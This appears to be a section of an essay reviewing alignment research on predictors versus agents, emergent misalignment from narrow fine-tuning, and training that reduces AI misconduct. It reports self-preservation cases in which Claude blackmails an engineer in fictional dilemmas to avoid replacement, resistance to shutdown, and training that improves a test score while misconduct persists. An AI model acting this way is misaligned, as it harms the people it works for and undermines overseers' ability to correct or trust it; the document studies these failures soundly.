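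Unlike an assistant planning its own essay, a predictor needs to stay uncertain about what other people might write. Suppose half of all writers begin a certain essay with history and half with a definition. A predictor that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has an average log loss of 0.69. An assistant that always plans to start with history might give that opening a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05. It will produce a well-organised essay, but its average loss when predicting other writers is higher, at 1.52.

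Li and colleagues suggested that this trade-off might be fundamental, and that general systems might combine a predictor with a separate agent. They tested a few models, such as Llama 2, that are weak by current standards, and measured how well the models predicted text, which isn't the same as how much they knew. For example, an assistant could know that half of all writers start with a definition and still habitually start with history.

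Later experiments suggest that how developers train a model affects both how well it completes tasks and how well it predicts the results of its actions. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on a text-based game in which an agent finds and handles household objects. They trained some copies only with rewards for completing tasks. They first trained others to predict what would happen after each action, then gave them the same rewards. On unfamiliar cases, the first group succeeded 71.9% of the time and the second 81.8%. Training with task rewards alone also made the model worse at predicting what would happen next, while the copies that had first learned to predict kept most of that ability.

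Xu and colleagues also looked at how each stage changed the network's connections. The changes from learning to predict and from learning to act responded to much the same features of the input, but they shifted the network's internal activity in almost entirely different directions. The agent did no worse when the researchers removed the part of the second stage's changes that overlapped with the 500 main output directions of the first. Learning to act therefore mostly added something to the model's predictions without overwriting them. This supports a separation between P and U inside a single network, although Xu and colleagues studied only two small models, one in this game and the other on tasks that mix software tools with conversation.

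It is less clear why learning to predict helps an agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that such training raised the accuracy of a model's predictions about its surroundings from 69.9% to 78.3%, and that the model used these predictions to reject bad plans before trying them. But *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) found that agents trained on wrong predictions still improved substantially. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than a better world model, so task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its surroundings.

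None of this requires a predictor to act. The results suggest that the trade-off Li and colleagues found is partly avoidable, and that developers who train only for results may make a model's forecasts worse without noticing. This is a practical reason to keep a separate predictor, regardless of how dangerous one thinks agents are.

### Changing conduct while ability stays

If values and ability are independent, developers should be able to change how a model behaves without changing what it can do. One striking piece of evidence that behaviour can change is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that after they trained models to write insecure code, the models gave harmful answers to open-ended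 questions about power and society.

Other researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in several model families, and a very small change to the network was enough to cause it. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

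Training a language model to write insecure code also made it behave worse in other ways. This supports the independence claim, because the same model can acquire much worse values without anyone rebuilding it. But it also shows that engineers can't simply change one part of a model's values and leave the rest as they were. The behaviours seem to be connected, perhaps because people who would deliberately write insecure code also tend to write other unpleasant things. Researchers still disagree about the explanation.

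In the Llama experiment, the researchers took the pattern of internal activity that represented honesty in the original model and added it to the misaligned one. This cut the rate of misaligned answers roughly in half and made the model more honest on a standard test than it had been before the bad training. The result suggests that the misaligned model still represented honesty in much the same way, and that bad training had changed how it used the concept more than whether it had the concept. This fits Dung's distinction between understanding morality and being moved by it.

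It is harder to establish whether a model's general ability survives harmful training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a single misalignment score can't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of competence, since either can produce bad advice. The study therefore measures ability separately and compares each harmful kind of training with a harmless one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is broad but uneven, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

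In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

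A third set of examples worked as well with much less data, even though it looked quite different from the test. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The results depended heavily on the quality of the advice, and misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values. Training on examples like the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct in separate audits, so a developer who relied on the score would think the model was safer than it was.

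These results suggest that a model's behaviour generalises better when the model learns reasons than when it learns a list of correct actions. They don't show that the model holds those reasons as final goals, since it could also have learned more about what a well-behaved AI would say. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out serious misconduct in untested situations.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and measured the effects on both conduct and ability. The best methods significantly reduced every kind of failure and largely preserved general ability. The improvements carried over to a test the agents hadn't used and to larger models. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate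 alignment failures* (2026) describes the methods as working "without degrading capabilities", which is slightly stronger than the paper's wording. The results are good evidence that developers can change conduct with little loss of ability when they already know how to measure the failure.

Unknown failures are harder to deal with. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey writes as an insider, leading this work at the company that ran the successful experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, narrow training causes bad behaviour in many contexts. Nobody has compared the two under the same conditions, so it is too early to conclude that bad values spread more easily than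 good ones.

Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning. This will make experiments like Google DeepMind's harder to interpret, because the researchers worked out why Gemini had resisted partly by reading what it wrote.

### The trouble with human text

All these experiments are limited because the models are not clear examples of a system without values. They learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including what people write about fear, loyalty, duty and death. Developers then trained them to be helpful and, in Claude's case, to have a particular character. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes that character in words like "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because the company expects a model trained on human text to reason with human concepts.

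This makes resistance to shutdown hard to interpret. A model might have worked out that it can't finish its maths problems if someone turns it off, as the argument about instrumental goals predicts. Or it might be continuing a familiar story in which a computer refuses to be turned off. Kutasov and colleagues think something like the second explanation accounts for much of Claude's earlier misconduct. They suggest that when its safety training didn't cover a situation, the model fell back on expectations about AI that it had probably learned from science fiction.

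Some experiments support the view that what a language model has read about AIs affects how it behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the task and the available actions were the same. An agent reasoning only from its goal would have no reason to behave differently because of the name. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's values and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

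Learning from human text can also make a model safer than a system without values would be. A language model may finish a proof without taking anyone's computers because taking them wouldn't serve its goal, or because it learned from people that stealing is wrong. The judges that protected refusals to help with surveillance show how strongly moral concerns can influence a model. Because those judges had values, their behaviour doesn't show how a judge without values would behave.

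Researchers could make the shutdown test less ambiguous by training a model on text with no stories about AI. Even then, the model would have read about many people who avoid death and finish what they start, so its resistance to shutdown could still be a habit learned from them.
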